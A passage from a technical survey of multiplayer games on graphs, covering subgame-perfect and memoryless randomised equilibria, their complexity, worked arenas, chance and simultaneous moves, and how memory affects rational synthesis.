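For a history *h* that ends in a vertex *v*, the *subgame* after *h* starts at *v*, but the players judge the whole play, including *h*. A player who reached a target in *h* has therefore already won the subgame. A choice of strategies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In any such equilibrium of the example, player 2 must move from *w* to *c*, so player 1 must move from *r* to *w*.

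According to Alluwaym and colleagues, Ummels proved in 2006 that such equilibria always exist in finite arenas for a large class of objectives that includes the four used here. Deterministic finite-memory strategies are enough.

To check whether strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a reachability game, we only need to consider deviations that change one move after one history. A player who gains by deviating reaches a target after finitely many steps, so finitely many changes are enough, and the last change that matters is profitable on its own. This is not true for Büchi objectives. Suppose a player wants to visit *v* infinitely often and can stay at *v* or leave it forever, but the player's strategy is always to leave. Staying a few times before leaving doesn't help, because the player gains only by staying forever, which takes infinitely many changes. Strategies form a *weak*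 subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player can gain in any subgame by making finitely many changes.

### Why it is harder to choose the winners

*Constrained existence problem for weak subgame perfect equilibria with ω-regular Boolean objectives* (Brihaye, Goeminne and colleagues, 2018) proved that the constrained existence problem for subgame-perfect equilibria is PSPACE-complete in reachability and safety games. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP, which contains the constrained existence problem for Nash equilibria, and the hardest problems in PSPACE are probably harder than any in NP.

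The hardness proof uses Boolean formulas whose variables take their values in a fixed order. Player E chooses some of the values and tries to make every clause true, and player A chooses the others. The token then passes through the clauses. Each clause has its own player, who can pass the token on or stop it at a vertex with a loop. This player wins if the clause is true or if they stop the token. E wins if nobody stops the token, and otherwise A wins.

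Suppose a formula has a single variable *y*, chosen by A, and the single clause "*y*". A can make the clause false, yet E wins in a Nash equilibrium where A makes *y* true and the clause's player passes the token on whatever A chooses. A cannot gain by making *y* false, because the token would still be passed on. But the clause's player would then lose, although they could win by stopping the token. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium they would stop it, so A can make *y* false and win.

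In this construction, E can win in a Nash equilibrium exactly when some assignment makes all clauses true. E can win in a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if E can make them all true whatever A chooses. Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Complexity of Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Quantitative Reachability Games* that the problem is also PSPACE-complete when players want to reach their targets as quickly as possible.

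### A set of lassos instead of a threat

In a Nash equilibrium, the coalition can punish a deviator without regard to its members' own payoffs, and it can ignore a second deviator. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the punishers must have no reason to abandon the punishment. The players therefore agree on a separate play for each player *i* and each vertex that *i* can move to, and they follow it whenever *i* deviates to that vertex. If someone deviates from this new play, they switch to another by the same rule.

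Whenever one of the plays passes through a vertex of player *i*, it must be at least as good for *i* as the play that would follow any deviation by *i* at that vertex. In the example, the play after player 1's move to *w* must go to *c*, because player 2 would deviate from any other play. Player 1 wins this play, so player 1 must also win the agreed play from *r*.

For prefix-independent objectives, Brihaye and colleagues show that such a set of plays exists exactly when there is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same winners. With n players and N vertices, n·N + 1 lassos of length at most 2N² are enough, and each player needs on the order of n·N³ memory states. For reachability and safety objectives, the right continuation also depends on who has already won or lost, which multiplies the memory bound by 2³ⁿ.

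Their algorithm finds the possible sets of winners by elimination. It first lists, for every vertex, the sets of players who win some play from there. It then repeats two steps:

1. Remove a set from a vertex if the vertex's owner is not in the set but could move to a successor where every listed set contains them.
2. Remove the same set from every other vertex where all plays with these winners have to pass through a vertex that no longer lists it.

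The list for *r* initially contains {1, 2}, {2} and the empty set. The algorithm removes the empty set from *w*, because player 2 can win by moving to *c*. The only play from *r* that nobody wins goes through *w*, so the algorithm removes the empty set from *r* too. Player 1 now wins in every set left at *w*, so the algorithm removes {2} from *r*, leaving only {1, 2}.

### Subgame-perfect equilibria without memory

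If it doesn't matter which players win, memoryless randomised strategies are enough for subgame-perfect equilibria too. Alluwaym and colleagues proved this in 2026 for finite arenas in which each player has a reachability, safety or simple Muller objective.

A *Muller objective* is a list of vertex sets, and the player wins if the set of vertices visited infinitely often is on the list. The objective is *simple* if, for every set on the list, either all its subsets or all its supersets are on the list too. Büchi objectives are simple because a winning set stays winning when vertices are added, and co-Büchi objectives because it stays winning when vertices are removed. Parity objectives with priorities 0, 1 and 2 are also simple, since some of their winning sets stay winning when vertices are added and the others when vertices are removed.

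The theorem gives a single choice of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every vertex, much as a uniformly winning strategy wins from every vertex of a winning region. From each vertex, every player wins with probability 0 or 1.

If memoryless strategies form an equilibrium from every vertex, they are also subgame-perfect for these objectives, because after any history each player has either already won or lost for good, or faces the same situation as in a game that starts at the current vertex. The converse is false. Suppose the only edge from a player's target *t* leads to *v*, where the player can stay or return to *t*. Always staying at *v* is subgame-perfect from *t*, because the player has already won, but it is not an equilibrium from *v*.

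### The algorithm

The algorithm fixes the players' moves one region at a time. We call a vertex *settled* once its move is fixed, and we record who wins from that vertex.

1. If an unsettled vertex has a settled successor from which its owner wins, fix the move to that successor.
2. If an unsettled vertex has several successors and its owner loses from a settled one, delete the edge to that one.
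3. If an unsettled vertex has only one successor left and it is settled, fix the move to it.
4. If no unsettled vertex has a settled successor, choose a strongly connected component of unsettled vertices that no remaining edge leaves. Check whether some player loses there if everyone picks moves uniformly at random, but could win from part of the component against random moves by the others. If so, choose a deterministic winning strategy for this player on that part, and delete the player's other edges there.
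5. If rule 4 finds no such player, let everyone in the component pick uniformly among the remaining edges, and settle all its vertices.

Each step settles a vertex or deletes an edge, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Solving the following arena requires all five rules. Player 1 wants to reach *e*, player 2 wants to reach *f*, and player 3 wants to avoid *c*.

| Vertex | Owner | Possible moves |
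|---|---|---|
| *a* | player 1 | *b* |
| *b* | player 3 | *a*, *c* |
| *c* | player 2 | *b* |
| *d* | player 1 | *a*, *e*, *f* |
| *e* | player 2 | *b*, *d* |
| *f* | player 1 | *d* |
| *g* | player 3 | *a*, *d* |

At the start, {*a*, *b*, *c*} is the only component with no outgoing edge. Random moves would eventually take the token to *c*, but if the token is at *a* or *b*, player 3 can prevent this by always moving from *b* to *a*.

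| Rule | What the algorithm does | Who wins from there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | deletes *b* → *c* | |
| 5 | settles *a* and *b* | player 3 |
| 3 | fixes *c* → *b* | nobody |
| 1 | fixes *g* → *a* | player 3 |
| 2 | deletes *d* → *a* and *e* → *b* | |
| 5 | settles *d*, *e* and *f*, with probability 1/2 for each of *d* → *e* and *d* → *f* | everyone |

After the deletions by rule 2, {*d*, *e*, *f*} is a component that no edge leaves. If moves there are random, the play visits all three vertices infinitely often with probability 1, so players 1 and 2 both reach their targets.

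A player can still deviate along a deleted edge, but never gains by doing so. An edge deleted by rule 2 leads to a settled vertex from which the edge's owner loses and cannot gain by deviating. The other unused edges at a vertex settled by rule 1 don't matter, because the vertex's owner already wins unless they have a safety objective and have lost at that vertex. The edges deleted by rule 4 belong to a player who wins without them.

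Rule 4 also works for simple Muller objectives. If a player loses when the token visits the whole component infinitely often, then every winning set inside the component has a superset that is not on the list. The player can therefore win only by keeping the token in a set whose subsets are also winning. If the others later give up some of their moves, the token visits fewer vertices, and the player still wins.

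### When the players have to randomise

If the only outgoing edge of every target and every forbidden vertex is a loop, as in the running arena, the players don't need to randomise. In a component with more than one vertex, the token then visits no target or forbidden vertex, so rule 5 can fix any remaining edge at each vertex. This gives a deterministic memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Without this restriction, randomisation can be necessary. Alluwaym and colleagues place six players *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* in a circle, in this order. Whoever has the token passes it to a neighbour. Players *a*, *c* and *e* each want the token to leave their own neighbourhood, which consists of the player and their two neighbours. Players *b*, *d* and *f* each want it never to leave theirs.

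If everyone passes at random, the token visits everyone, so the reachability players win, and no single safety player can prevent this. The choices of *a*, *c* and *e* show that no deterministic memoryless strategies form an equilibrium from every vertex.

- **All three pass in the same direction**, say *a* to *b*, *c* to *d* and *e* to *f*. Each safety player must then pass the token back to keep it nearby. Player *a* loses, but would win by passing to *f*, who passes to *e*.
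- **Two of them pass to the same player**, say *a* and *c* to *b*, while *e* passes to *f*. Player *f* must pass back to *e*. If *d* passes to *c*, player *e* loses but would win by passing to *d*. If *d* passes to *e* instead, both *a* and *c* could win by passing away from *b*. But *b* always passes to the same neighbour, and that neighbour gets the token back each time and loses.

The other cases are mirror images or rotations of these. To rule out deterministic memoryless subgame-perfect equilibria too, Alluwaym and colleagues add a starting vertex from which a seventh player can give the token to any of the other six.

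The example mixes reachability and safety objectives, so it leaves open whether deterministic memoryless equilibria always exist when all players have reachability objectives or all have safety objectives. The question is open for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria.

### A Muller game with no memoryless equilibrium

For other Muller objectives, even randomisation may not be enough. In another example by Alluwaym and colleagues, player 1 chooses between *a* and *b*, player 2 then chooses between *c* and *d*, and they repeat this forever. The winner depends on which of these four vertices the token visits infinitely often.

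| Visited infinitely often | Winner |
|---|---|
| *a* and *c*, or *b* and *d* | player 1 |
| *a* and *d*, or *b* and *c* | player 2 |
| *c*, *d* and only one of *a* and *b* | player 1 |
| *a*, *b* and only one of *c* and *d* | player 2 |
| all four | nobody |

If both players randomise, both lose, and either could win by sticking to a single move. If only one randomises, that player loses but could win by always making the right move. If neither randomises, the loser could win by switching to the other move. So no memoryless Nash equilibrium exists, although equilibria with finite memory do.

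These objectives mirror the simple ones: for every *losing* set, either all subsets or all supersets lose as well.

### No memory, no choice of winners

The algorithm finds an equilibrium, but we cannot choose who wins in it. In the example with seven vertices, everyone would win from *g* if player 3 moved to *d*, and this would also be a memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium. The algorithm never finds it because it must fix the move at *g* before it processes {*d*, *e*, *f*}, and by then player 3 already wins by moving to *a*.

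Sometimes no memoryless equilibrium has the winners we want. In the four-player arena from the discussion of memory, deterministic memoryless strategies cannot make players 1 and 2 both win, and randomised ones cannot guarantee it. If player 1 moves from *a* to *t2* with positive probability, the move may happen on the first visit to *a*, before the token has reached *t1*. If player 1 never moves there, player 2 loses.

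On this arena, the algorithm produces an equilibrium in which either only player 3 wins from *a* or nobody does, depending on whether it fixes player 1's move at *d* as going to *t3* or to *t4*.

### Chance moves

The algorithm relies on each player either winning or losing with probability 1 from every settled vertex. Chance moves can produce winning probabilities between 0 and 1, and memoryless equilibria may then fail to exist, even in turn-based reachability games whose targets have only loops. Alluwaym and colleagues cite earlier work for this. A game with three players in a circle illustrates how it happens.

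A chance move decides who gets the token first. The player with the token can stop the game or pass the token to the next player in the circle. If a player stops, the player before them wins, the player after them loses, and the one who stopped wins with probability 1/2. If nobody ever stops, everyone loses.

Suppose each player *i* uses a memoryless strategy that stops with probability pᵢ. Player 1 can stop at once and win with probability 1/2, or pass and stop if the token comes back. Passing is better if

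p₂ + ½·(1 − p₂)·(1 − p₃) > ½, which simplifies to p₂ > (1 − p₂)·p₃.

The same holds for the other players with the numbers rotated.

- If all three probabilities are positive, passing cannot be better for anyone. Then p₂ ≤ (1 − p₂)·p₃ < p₃, and likewise p₃ < p₁ and p₁ < p₂, which is impossible.
- If one of them is 0, we can number the players so that p₁ = 0. If p₂ is positive, player 3 does better by stopping, so p₃ = 1. But then player 2 does better by passing, so p₂ = 0, a contradiction.
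- This leaves p₁ = p₂ = 0. If p₃ is positive, player 1 does better by stopping. If p₃ = 0, nobody ever wins, and each player would rather stop.

So the game has no memoryless Nash equilibrium, even with randomisation. Equilibria with memory still exist, because threats work in turn-based games with chance moves. Memoryless equilibria can also fail to exist for safety objectives, as Hansen and Raskin showed in 2019 with a turn-based game that has chance moves. Chance also makes it harder to choose the winners. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that the constrained existence problem is undecidable for games with chance moves and reachability or Büchi objectives.

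### Simultaneous moves and suspects

To carry out a threat, the players must also know whom to punish. In turn-based games, the deviator is the owner of the vertex where the token left the intended play. If players move simultaneously and see only the resulting vertex, several of them may be suspects.

Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose 0 or 1 at *s*. If they choose the same number, the token goes to *n*, whose only edge is a loop. Otherwise it goes to *w*, where player 3 moves it to *t1* or *t2*. Player 1 wants to reach *t1*, and player 2 wants to reach *t2*. The agreement is that both choose 0.

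Player 3 could punish player 1 by moving to *t2*, or player 2 by moving to *t1*. But when the token arrives at *w*, player 3 cannot tell whether player 1 or player 2 chose 1. Every move from *w* rewards one of these two suspects, so no threat can sustain the agreement, even though the coalition could defeat each of them separately.

Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, handle this with a turn-based game between two new players, Eve and Adam. In this *suspect game*, a position consists of a vertex and a set of suspects, which at first contains everyone. Each round has three steps:

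1. Eve proposes a move for every original player.
2. Adam chooses the next vertex, which may differ from the one that Eve's proposal leads to.
3. A player remains a suspect only if they could have caused this step by changing just their own move.

If Adam follows the proposal, the set of suspects stays the same. Eve wins if no player who remains a suspect forever does better than on the intended play. A play is the outcome of a deterministic Nash equilibrium exactly when Eve can propose moves that follow it and can win the suspect game whenever Adam deviates from that play.

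If the suspects have reachability objectives and lose the intended play, Eve must keep the token away from all their targets. She can do this with a trap, as before, but her moves may depend on the set of suspects as well as the vertex.

The number of reachable positions is polynomial in the size of the game if the input lists the result of every combination of moves. A step with k suspects requires each suspect to have at least two possible moves, so the list has at least 2ᵏ entries. For the four objectives, the constrained problem is therefore no harder than in turn-based games, up to polynomial factors. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) builds on the same construction.

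However, an equilibrium may not exist. If two players simultaneously choose 0 or 1 once, and one wins when the numbers match while the other wins when they differ, the loser can always gain by switching. This game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Reachability games with simultaneous moves do not all have one even then, but for every ε > 0 they have memoryless randomised strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

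### How memory affects rational synthesis

In cooperative rational synthesis, a designer looks for an equilibrium in which the system wins. In a two-player game with opposed goals, giving the environment more memory can only hurt the system. *Memory Requirements in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Feinstein and Kupferman, 2026) shows that this extra memory can also help the system when the goals overlap.

In one of their examples, the environment can move from v₀ to v₁, where the token stays, or to v₂. From v₂ the environment repeatedly chooses between v₃ and v₄, which both lead back to v₂. The system wants to visit v₃ infinitely often, and the environment wants to visit v₁ or v₄ infinitely often. An environment with two memory states can alternate between v₃ and v₄, so both players win. A deterministic memoryless strategy always makes the same choice at v₂, so if the system wins, the environment loses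 and wants to deviate. If the system owns v₂ instead, it needs the two memory states.

Allowing more memory hurts the system if we change the goals in this arena. Suppose the system's goal is to reach v₁ and the environment's goal is to visit both v₃ and v₄ infinitely often. A memoryless environment cannot achieve its goal, so it gains nothing by deviating from a play that goes to v₁. With two memory states, it can achieve its goal by going to v₂ and alternating between v₃ and v₄.

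The environment's new goal requires memory even in a two-player game. Feinstein and Kupferman prove that this harm cannot occur if all players have reachability objectives or all have Büchi objectives. In both cases, if a solution exists when the environment's components must use memoryless strategies, even for their deviations, one also exists when they have unlimited memory.

The proof uses uniformly winning strategies. Suppose component *i* loses the agreed play, and the other components keep to their memoryless strategies. The system can defeat *i* from every vertex that *i* owns along this play, since otherwise *i* would have had a profitable memoryless deviation. The system follows the agreed play and, if *i* deviates, switches to a uniformly winning strategy against *i*, which works no matter how much memory *i* has. The system may have to give up its original strategy, which only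 had to deter memoryless deviations.

They also consider *strong Nash equilibria*, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Here, extra memory can hurt the system even with Büchi objectives. For example, two components may be able to leave the agreed play only by acting together, after which one of them repeatedly chooses between their two targets. Without memory, this component always chooses the same target, so the other gains nothing from joining. With two memory states, it can alternate between the targets so that both components gain.

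Deterring groups also takes much more memory. For ordinary Nash equilibria, Feinstein and Kupferman construct games with k players in which every component needs k − 2 states, because it may have to punish any one of the k − 2 other components. For strong equilibria, they construct games in which a component may have to remember a group of m deviators, which takes at least as many states as there are ways to choose m players out of k − 3. With 23 players and groups of ten, that is at least 184,756 states. In Büchi games, a number of states exponential in k is always enough, and deciding whether a solution exists is PSPACE-complete.
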